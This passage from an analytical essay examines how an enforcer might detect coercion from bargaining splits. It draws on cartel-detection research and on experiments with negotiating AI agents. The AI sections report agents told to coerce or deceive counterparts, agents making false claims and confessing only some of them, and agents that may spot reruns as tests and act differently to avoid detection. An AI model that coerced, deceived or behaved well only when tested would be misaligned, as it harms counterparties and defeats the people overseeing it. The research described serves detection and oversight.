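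Spreading the gain over more deals is also riskier for A, because A must keep its threat credible for longer and B has more chances to report the threat or find another partner. If A has a 2% chance of losing its hold on B at each deal, it has a 96% chance of keeping that hold through two deals and a 67% chance of keeping it through 20.

### Taking the gain where nobody measures it

A and B could divide the money equally while B gives A something else, such as free work or better terms on an unrelated contract. A screen that covers only the money would show no excess.

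B often loses more from concessions of this kind than A gains, and this waste gives B substantial protection. Suppose the screen holds the money at 50/50, the threat point is (−5, −45), and A gains 80% of what B loses through concessions. Under the Nash solution, B gives up 13.1 and A gains 10.5, about half the 20 that A could have taken in money. If A gains only 60% of what B loses, B gives up 1.7 and A gains 1. A gains nothing from the threat if that percentage is below about 58%.

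Some hidden gains waste very little, however. B might pay a company that A owns, and A would value this nearly as much as cash. If the recipient is independent of A, it may keep part of the money, and it is another possible witness. An enforcer can count payments to A's affiliates as part of A's share, but only if it knows who they are.

### False alternatives and false patience

If A convinces the enforcer that another buyer had offered it 70, the reference split becomes 70/30 under the outside option principle and the excess disappears. This disguise lets A keep the whole 20 in money, but A risks being caught in a lie.

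Let v be the chance that the enforcer discovers the lie. If it does, A loses its excess of 20 and pays a penalty P. Lying pays only if (1 − v) × 20 is more than v × P, so the penalty that deters it is

P = 20 × (1 − v) / v.

This is 20 if the enforcer discovers half of all lies, 60 if it discovers a quarter and 180 if it discovers a tenth.

If the enforcer asks the other buyer about the offer, that buyer may lie for A. A binding offer is better evidence, since whoever signs it might have to honour it. If A claims to be patient, the enforcer can check its borrowing costs in loan documents, but these don't show how badly A needed this deal.

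A might also invent an offer to deceive B instead of the enforcer. An enforcer who found the offer was false could mistake this bluff for a threat.

### How cartels avoid suspicion

Cartels are the nearest well-studied case, because their members want high prices and know that customers and authorities may be watching. *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) models a cartel that is more likely to be detected when its prices change sharply, and that must also keep its members from undercutting one another. The cartel raises its price gradually, then either holds it steady or lets it fall somewhat, because the members would not stick to the highest price for long.

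Real cartels have raised prices gradually. *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path* (Harrington, 2006) describes a cartel in district heating pipes that planned to raise prices by 30% over two years by reducing its discounts in steps. Cartels may do this to avoid detection, but gradual increases may also meet less resistance from buyers, and the members may not know at first how high a price they can sustain.

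A coercer could likewise evade an enforcer who looks for sudden changes by raising its share gradually. If A raises its share by 2 in each deal, it takes ten deals to go from 50 to 70. Over those deals it forgoes a total of 90 compared with taking 70 from the start, but after that it gets its full excess of 20 every time. Under a threshold of 60, it would forgo 10 in every deal for as long as the threshold lasted.

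The form of the penalty matters too. Harrington, in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, finds that a cartel's long-run price falls if detection becomes more likely or courts raise the damages multiple, but does not depend on the size of a fixed fine. When only price changes arouse suspicion, a high but steady price draws no more suspicion than a lower one, so a fixed fine gives the cartel no reason to choose the lower price. Damages do give it a reason, because they grow with the overcharge. By the same logic, an enforcer who screens for changes in a split should make the penalty grow with the excess.

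Disguising the split can itself leave traces. *Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2006) models a cartel whose buyers become suspicious when prices look anomalous. While the cartel is raising its price, the price responds little to changes in its costs. Even later, it responds much less than it would under competition or a simple monopoly, so unusually stable prices may be a sign of collusion. Similarly, if honest shares have a standard deviation of 10, an enforcer might wonder about a party that gets 59 or 60 every time, though a long-term contract with fixed terms would be an innocent explanation.

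### Screens that help the cartel

A badly chosen screen can make matters worse. In an example from Ortner and colleagues, two firms bid for a series of contracts that cost them nothing to carry out. The lowest bid wins, and the buyer will pay up to 100. Each firm values money from the next contract at 40% of money from this one. If both keep the price at 100 and each wins half the time, each expects a stream of income worth 83. A firm that bids slightly under 100 wins almost 100 immediately, and then a price war leaves both firms with nothing. Undercutting is therefore more profitable, so the cartel can't last.

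Now suppose the authority investigates both firms whenever the winning price changes sharply, which is a common way to look for cartels. Undercutting starts a price war, which triggers an investigation. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm will risk undercutting, so the policy sustains a cartel that would otherwise have broken down.

An enforcer who flagged sudden changes in a split could help a coercer in much the same way. If A has taken 70 for years and B finally refuses, A's share drops and the enforcer investigates. If an investigation would be expensive for both of them, B has another reason to keep giving A 70.

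Ortner and colleagues recommend "asymptotically safe" tests, which a firm that competes is almost certain to pass given enough data, whatever its costs and information and whatever the other firms do. A cartel therefore can't use such a test to punish a member that defects and competes. The researchers prove that safe tests do not significantly widen the range of collusive schemes that firms can sustain.

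One safe test looks for firms that lose too many auctions by a tiny margin. If bids cost something to prepare, firms bid only when they expect a reasonable profit from winning, so a competing firm in that position would bid slightly less and win far more often. In the simplest case, a cartel of two firms earns the most when both bid the maximum price every time, but then it fails the test. To pass, it has to accept a lower price in some auctions.

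In an appendix to a later version, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) show how this small loss can destroy the cartel. Suppose each bid costs 5 to prepare, so two firms earn 90 between them at a price of 100, and they are only just patient enough to sustain that price. If the test reduces what they expect to earn on later contracts to an average of 85, the highest price they can sustain now is 94.4, which earns them 84.4. This lowers the average they could expect one contract earlier, so the price they could sustain then is lower still. With enough contracts before the test, the cartel's gains approach zero.

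A single coercer has no partner who might undercut it, so this kind of collapse doesn't happen with threats between two parties. A screen can still reduce the coercer's gain, as the threshold of 60 does.

### Evidence from Japanese auctions

Researchers have looked for adaptation in Japanese public works auctions. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) reports that losing bids very close to the winning bid were strangely rare in 7,111 city auctions and 78,272 national ones. If a firm's closest rival regularly bids more than 1% above it, the firm could bid 1% more and still win, so a firm that was competing would raise its bids. Chassang and colleagues prove that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about one another, if winning one auction doesn't affect a firm's later costs.

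The data also included four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority accused of rigging bids. In three of them, the gap around the winning bid disappeared after the authority began investigating. The fourth group, makers of pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

Ortner and colleagues suggest that cartels leave this gap because authorities often treat close bids as suspicious. In about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, close bids were rare, and so were winning bids just below the reserve price, the most the city would pay. They call this evidence suggestive and mention another explanation, that the gap arises from how a mediator coordinates the cartel's bids. Whatever its cause, the gap is grounds for a second safe test, so a cartel that avoids close bids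 to pass one test can fail the other.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested adaptation more directly by telling firms how they had been caught. They used auctions in which Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation divides each proposal's quality rating by its price, and the highest score wins. Under competition, who wins is a matter of chance when two scores are nearly tied, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have bid the same price on average. If a cartel has chosen a low-quality firm to win, the cartel's higher-quality members have to bid much higher prices to lose.

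Kawai and Nakabayashi selected 240 firms whose bids looked collusive from more than 4,000. They chose 107 of these at random, in groups, and in February 2019 sent each one a letter explaining the method and the firm's own results. The table shows how much higher the narrow losers' prices were than the winners' among firms that had failed this test.

| | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
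| Firms that received a letter | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Firms that did not | 1.9% | 1.4% |

About 5% of the possible assignments would produce a difference this favourable to the firms with letters by chance. In a second test, which compared the scores of firms with nearly equal prices, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The firms seem to have kept colluding. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, whereas they usually fall sharply when a cartel breaks up. Losing firms, however, more often bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose. Those bids no longer produced the near ties that the test relies on, but it is a well-known sign of bid-rigging when firms effectively stop competing.

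The letters came without publicity or any sign of official action. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast this with dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange, who changed their quotes immediately after newspapers reported that they might be colluding. Telling a coercer privately that its splits look suspicious might therefore only teach it how to hide them.

The experiment also supports using several screens together, because to pass this one without cutting the winning bid, the firms had to do something another screen could detect. Harrington (2015), in *Behavioral Screening*, argues more generally that even strategic cartels can't evade some screens, because evading them would cost too much.

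### How an enforcer could respond

Scoring whole relationships works best against a coercer who spreads its gain. Cartels do something similar when their members take turns winning, so the scheme is visible only over many auctions. Chassang and Kawai (2025) describe a test for this in *Collusion in Public Procurement*. Under competition, firms that narrowly win and firms that narrowly lose should be similar in other respects, including how much work they have recently won. In the Japanese data, narrow winners had recently won less work than narrow losers.

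The same method worked on school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati had agreed that each would keep the districts it already served. Narrow winners around Cincinnati were much more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier, while in the rest of Ohio they were about equally likely. The method is convincing because only chance should separate narrow winners from narrow losers. Two parties dividing a sum have no near ties, so an enforcer who adds up A's gains from B still has to separate the effect of a threat from the effect of A's lasting advantages.

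Secret or random screens address a different problem: A can aim just below a known threshold. Suppose the enforcer secretly draws a new threshold between 50 and 70 for each deal. Each unit A takes above 50 then raises the chance of an investigation by 5 percentage points. If A would lose more than 20 from an investigation, no extra unit is worth the risk, so A takes 50. With a published threshold of 60, A would have kept an excess of 10.

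This also hurts an honest A whose patience would earn it 60, because it faces the same calculation and gives up its advantage. Secrecy may not last either, since every investigation reveals something about what triggered it. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Kawai and Nakabayashi advise regulators to be careful about sharing details if firms can cheaply conceal the evidence. An enforcer could follow this advice by announcing that it screens deals without explaining how. The announcement alone is enough to deter some coercers.

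Verifying claims about alternatives burdens honest parties less, at least those who kept records. It would stop A from inventing a rival offer but would do nothing about small or hidden gains. Verifying the claims in every deal would also be expensive, so an enforcer would probably do it only after a screen had flagged a deal.

An enforcer could also weaken the threat instead of watching the split. Chassang and Kawai suggest that a buyer who suspects a cartel but can't prove it should change the auction. Some Japanese municipalities guaranteed a minimum price, which limits how severely a cartel can punish a disloyal member with a price war. Bids then fell in auctions that were probably rigged. Similarly, if an enforcer arranged a backup supplier for B, so that B would lose 15 instead of 45 if A carried out its threat, Nash's formula would give A 55 instead of 70. This would work however A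 planned to disguise its gain, but the enforcer would have to know what A could threaten.

### What no screen of outcomes can see

A test of splits that every honest party would pass, whatever its patience, skill or outside option, would catch very little coercion. If each side would get 20 if talks failed peacefully, an honest A with enough bargaining weight could get almost 80 out of 100. A coercer can take the same amount, so the test would have to pass both.

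Other threats leave no unusual split to measure. Two threats that cancel each other out can produce exactly the reference split. A threat can also prevent a deal, as when A frightens B out of selling to C. There is then no split at all, just as Brown's absence from Malibu doesn't reveal what Green said.

Widespread coercion can also distort the comparison. Suppose the enforcer takes its reference split from similar deals in the same industry, and a few powerful firms have threatened all their suppliers. If every supplier gets 30, the enforcer will conclude that 70/30 is normal and find no excess in any of the coerced deals. The first supplier to resist and get 50 would look suspicious instead.

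## What changes when the bargainers are AI agents?

An enforcer can't tell what an uncoerced split would look like if the only deals it can use for comparison may also have been coerced. If the bargainers are AI agents, the enforcer may be able to find out by running the same negotiators again under different conditions. An agent here is a language model that makes and accepts offers for a person or a company. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers.

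### Coercion between agents

Smith and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on threats between agents. In three of their tasks, one agent, the influencer, asked another, the target, to approve a plan for using personal data, software with a security flaw, or a research report. The target's written policy gave it grounds to reject each request. In the coercion runs, the researchers told the influencer to coerce the target and gave it ways to make things worse for the target or a named person in the scenario. In the baseline runs, the influencer made the same request without that instruction. The researchers tested 18 pairs of models, with 100 runs of each kind per scenario.

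The instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points. The rise was 15.0 points among runs in which the influencer attempted coercion and broke none of the experiment's rules. The two figures differ largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The larger figure is less reliable, since the runs with an attempt may differ from the others in ways that affect approval. Correcting for this selection gives 9.5 points, or about 6 after allowing for another source of bias. The effect also varied a lot between tasks. Coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviews, but among attempts it raised approval by about 30 points in each of the other two tasks.

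The targets' approval messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned a threat or its costs, but none gave the threat as a reason for approving. When targets rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. An enforcer who searched the targets' messages for complaints about coercion would therefore mostly find threats that had failed.

Suppose a target approves 10% of requests in baseline runs without coercion and 16% in runs with it. Coercion accounts for six of every 16 approvals in the coerced runs. But nobody could pick out those six by reading, because all 16 transcripts may contain a threat, an argument and an approval that cites only the argument. The effect shows up only as a difference between the two approval rates, and detecting a difference of this size with 80% reliability would take about 490 runs of each kind.

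Smith and colleagues suggest that the targets may have been silent because the arguments alone won their approval, or because the arguments let them concede without appearing to back down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures the effect of telling an agent to coerce, not the effect of the threat itself. About 42% of the coercion transcripts also contained a false claim, and an influencer told to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, whereas baseline runs ended at the target's first decision. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same instruction and number of turns, but give only one group the means of harm.

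### When threats make talks fail

In another task, two agents negotiated a meeting time for the people they represented. The influencer scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no meeting. It got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of baseline runs. Coercion raised this to 53.5%, but 44.7% of the negotiations with coercion ended without a deal, so the average score was about 0.54, close to the 0.5 that an agent would have scored by always settling for an acceptable slot.

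The researchers also told influencers to persuade or deceive. The last column below recalculates the results for an enforcer who sees only completed deals.

| Instruction to the influencer | Preferred slot, all runs | No deal | Preferred slot, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 97% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 80% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 56% |

An enforcer who knew the baseline would have good reason to think that an influencer that got its preferred slot had done something unusual. It would find it much harder to tell whether the influencer had used coercion or deception, because the preferred slot is only 1.2 times as common in coerced deals as in deceptive ones. Failures are more informative, since coerced talks collapsed more than three times as often as deceptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the shorter limit on coerced talks, which had eight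 turns instead of 12. Most of the breakdowns also occurred with one target model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an enforcer would have to compare failure rates for the same counterpart.

### How far skill alone skews a deal

Agents of unequal ability can reach very lopsided deals without any threat. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over second-hand and retail goods in 15,000 negotiations, covering every combination of buyer and seller. Each agent knew its own limit but not the other's, and the seller named the first price. All pairs negotiated over the same items, so differences in the goods can't explain the results.

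| Seller | Buyer | Average split (seller/buyer) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88/12 |
| o3 | o3 | 68/32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3 | 52/48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | o3 | 38/62 |

An enforcer who expected an equal split and applied Nash's formula to the first row would infer a threat with a net harm of 77. The second row is a harder case for the enforcer because two copies of one model, which are equally able by construction, came close to the 70/30 split of the running example. When selling, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and the copy of o3 on the buying side did not fully make up for this.

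Liang and Xu found an even more extreme case among newer models. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91% of the gain. Buyers facing a copy of themselves averaged 40% of the gain for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Ability mattered too, as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from the stronger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini.

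An agent's results against one opponent are an imperfect guide to its results against another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 54% as a buyer against itself but averaged 67% against the other two companies' best models. This limits what an enforcer could learn from a standard test. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests each agent against a counterpart that follows fixed rules, so that differences in results come from the agent. This is a sensible way to rank agents, but a reference split for A and B should come from A bargaining with B.

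Studies that report prices instead of shares of the surplus can make skill look less important than it is. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that weak models selling to a strong one earned up to 14% less than the strong model did against itself, while weak buyers paid only about 2% more. If Aruna's weak agent sold her house for £51,600, which is 14% less than £60,000, Mohan would get 92% of the £20,000 surplus.

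Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the only one of these experiments with real belongings. Its agents traded the possessions of 69 employees. The company ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly assigned each person either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the strong model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the strong model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was.

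People with the weaker agent did not notice the difference. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. An enforcer that relied on complaints would have heard of nothing unusual. The same might be true if a threat had caused the difference, because a person who never watches the talks may not know that anybody threatened their agent.

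### Formulas for the reference split

Agents also respond to bargaining power less than theory predicts. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the theoretical benchmark gave the buyer 13% when the seller was much more patient and 91% when the buyer was. Buyers actually averaged 40% and 71%, so the gap between the two cases was about two-fifths as large as predicted. The agents in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) largely ignored their leverage. Sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened at very high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. As with people, these weak responses can produce an excess even when nobody made a threat.

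A deal that leaves a party worse off than refusing is poor evidence of a threat if that party is a weak agent, because weak agents accept such deals by mistake. It is much better evidence if the party is a capable agent. When Bergemann and colleagues tested items on which no price could benefit both sides, o3 as the buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of the talks. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between copies of the same model, the weakest tier of models reached loss-making agreements 19.2% of the time and the best tier never did.

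### Threats against a surrogate goal

Calculating the threat from the split assumes that an agent bargains over what its principal, the person or company it represents, actually stands to lose. A principal can break this link by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to redirect threats toward something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business suffers no damage.

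In the running example, A's threat would cost A 5 and B 45. Suppose B's agent has a surrogate goal, and A threatens to burn 5 of its own money instead. If the agent reacts as it would to the original threat, the split is still 70/30, and an enforcer would still calculate a net harm of 40. That calculation reflects how the agent bargains but overstates the harm to B, who would lose nothing if the talks failed.

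A surrogate goal would also defeat a useful check. An enforcer can normally rule out a threat as the whole explanation if A could not have done enough damage to account for its share. Here A cannot hurt B and still gains 20, so the enforcer would have to know what B's agent cares about. A surrogate goal works only if potential threateners know about it and believe in it, which gives B a reason to publish it. The enforcer may therefore be able to find out.

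Whether to pursue A in such a case depends on whether the enforcer wants to prevent the damage from failed threats or to stop people from profiting by threats. The surrogate goal has already prevented most of that damage, but A still profits because B gives up 20 as before.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money:

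- They explained the surrogate goal in the model's instructions.
- They trained the model to answer the substitute threat as it had answered the ordinary one.
- They split the task into three separate prompts, which detected a substitute threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- They used the same three prompts with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

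Training and the three-prompt approach matched the model's ordinary reactions about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The three-prompt approach also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. Separating the prompts matters because a model told that no real harm was at stake might be less likely to give in.

These tests only loosely resemble real bargaining. The agents could only give in or refuse, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The final prompt in the three-prompt method also contains a threat of real harm that A never made, so an enforcer who read only that part of the log could accuse A of the wrong threat.

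### What logs and instructions can show

Agents can leave much better records than people do. In the system that Bergemann and colleagues built, every offer, acceptance and rejection is a separate machine-readable command, and each agent writes down reasoning that its opponent doesn't see. An enforcer could require agents in sensitive markets to keep such records. It would then know who offered what and when, which is often enough to rule out a claim that the parties met halfway.

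The private reasoning is harder to use. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats direct access to agents' strategic arguments as an advantage, but cautions that the arguments are text that models generate under experimental instructions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could state what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge in their offers. So if A's agent notes in its log that B fears a shutdown, that is weak evidence that the fear shaped A's demands, and the absence of such a note is weak evidence that it didn't.

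Asking the agent afterwards may not help much either. In their deception runs, Smith and colleagues asked influencers whether they had said anything they believed to be false. The models acknowledged between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their false claims, so an enforcer who relied on confessions would punish the more candid models.

An agent's instructions are more useful because, if they set its patience as a number, the enforcer can use that number to calculate the reference split. But patience and the other factors that Liang and Xu varied explained only about 15% of the variation in individual splits, so the instructions would seldom explain the split in a particular deal.

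Instructions to make threats would be strong evidence of intent, but not of an effect on the outcome. In Anthropic's market, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices after the company adjusted for their higher asking prices. A model may also make threats it was not instructed to make, so a lack of such instructions does not show that no threats were made.

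The enforcer would also need to decide which statements count as threats. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) counts a statement as a threat only if an agent states or implies a bad consequence for non-compliance in order to pressure its partner. Neutral warnings about the rules of the game don't count. A language model could apply such a rule to millions of transcripts, but it would miss a commitment that neither agent mentions. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers. That distinction also matters for targets, since an agent that mistakes an offer for a threat may refuse a good deal.

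### Rerunning the negotiation

An enforcer can copy AI agents and repeat their negotiation with A unable to harm B but just as skilled and patient as before, which is hardly ever possible with people. Anthropic's market experiment applied the same principle to skill by keeping the people and goods the same in every run and changing the model behind some of the agents.

Suppose the enforcer runs the talks 100 times with the power and 100 times without it, and A's share has a standard deviation of 10 in each set. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.4, so even an effect of 3 would be distinguishable from chance. The enforcer can measure the effect without a bargaining formula or a correction for market conditions, which are the same in both sets.

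The unchanged version needs rerunning too, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at its least random setting. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a careful version of this method for a group game. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day of play, then replayed them both with one player's wording altered and with nothing altered. To reduce random differences, they kept the two versions identical up to the first changed speech. An enforcer could likewise restart the talks just before A acquired its means of harm.

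This gives the average effect of the power, but a court may want to know its effect on one deal. If A got 70 in that deal, and reruns without the power range from 40 to 75, A might have got 70 anyway. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) offers a partial answer. Its method uses the record of a run to infer the chance factors behind it, then estimates what would have happened in that same run under a different instruction. In a test on mobile network control, this was more accurate than rerunning the agent. The method requires access to the model's inner workings and a good simulator of its surroundings, which in a negotiation would include the other side's agent.

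Rerunning the bargaining without A's power to hurt B can miss threats against a surrogate goal. If B's agent responds to threats to burn money, the split stays at 70/30, so the enforcer would have to remove A's ability to burn money as well.

#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a rerun as a test may behave differently. Smith and colleagues did not control for this in their experiment. They point out that a model might behave better because it has learned to be safe when tested, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

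Suppose A gains 20 from its threats in real deals, but its agent recognises 80% of reruns as tests and makes no threats in those. The measured effect falls to 4, and under Nash's formula the enforcer would infer a net harm of 8 instead of 40. If the agent recognised every rerun, the enforcer would clear A. One safeguard is to compare the reruns with the real deals. If A averages 70 in real deals but only 54 in reruns that are meant to leave its power intact, the reruns are missing something that affects the outcome, though it might be innocent, such as a message from a client.

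#### Commitments that nobody states

B's agent may concede because it expects A's agent to retaliate, even if neither agent mentions retaliation. Searching the log for threats would then find nothing. Rerunning the talks with copies of the agents could still reveal the effect, because it would show how B's agent behaves when A can no longer do harm. This is the best argument for using copies rather than relying on transcripts.

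Rerunning the talks without the threat works as a test only if B's agent reacts to the change. An agent trained on years of deals in which suppliers gave way to A might keep conceding even when told that A is now harmless. The split would then be 70/30 in both versions, and the enforcer would attribute it to A's skill when it began with suppliers' fear of A. To find the threat, the enforcer would have to rerun the talks with an agent that was never trained on those deals, and that agent might also differ from the old one in skill.
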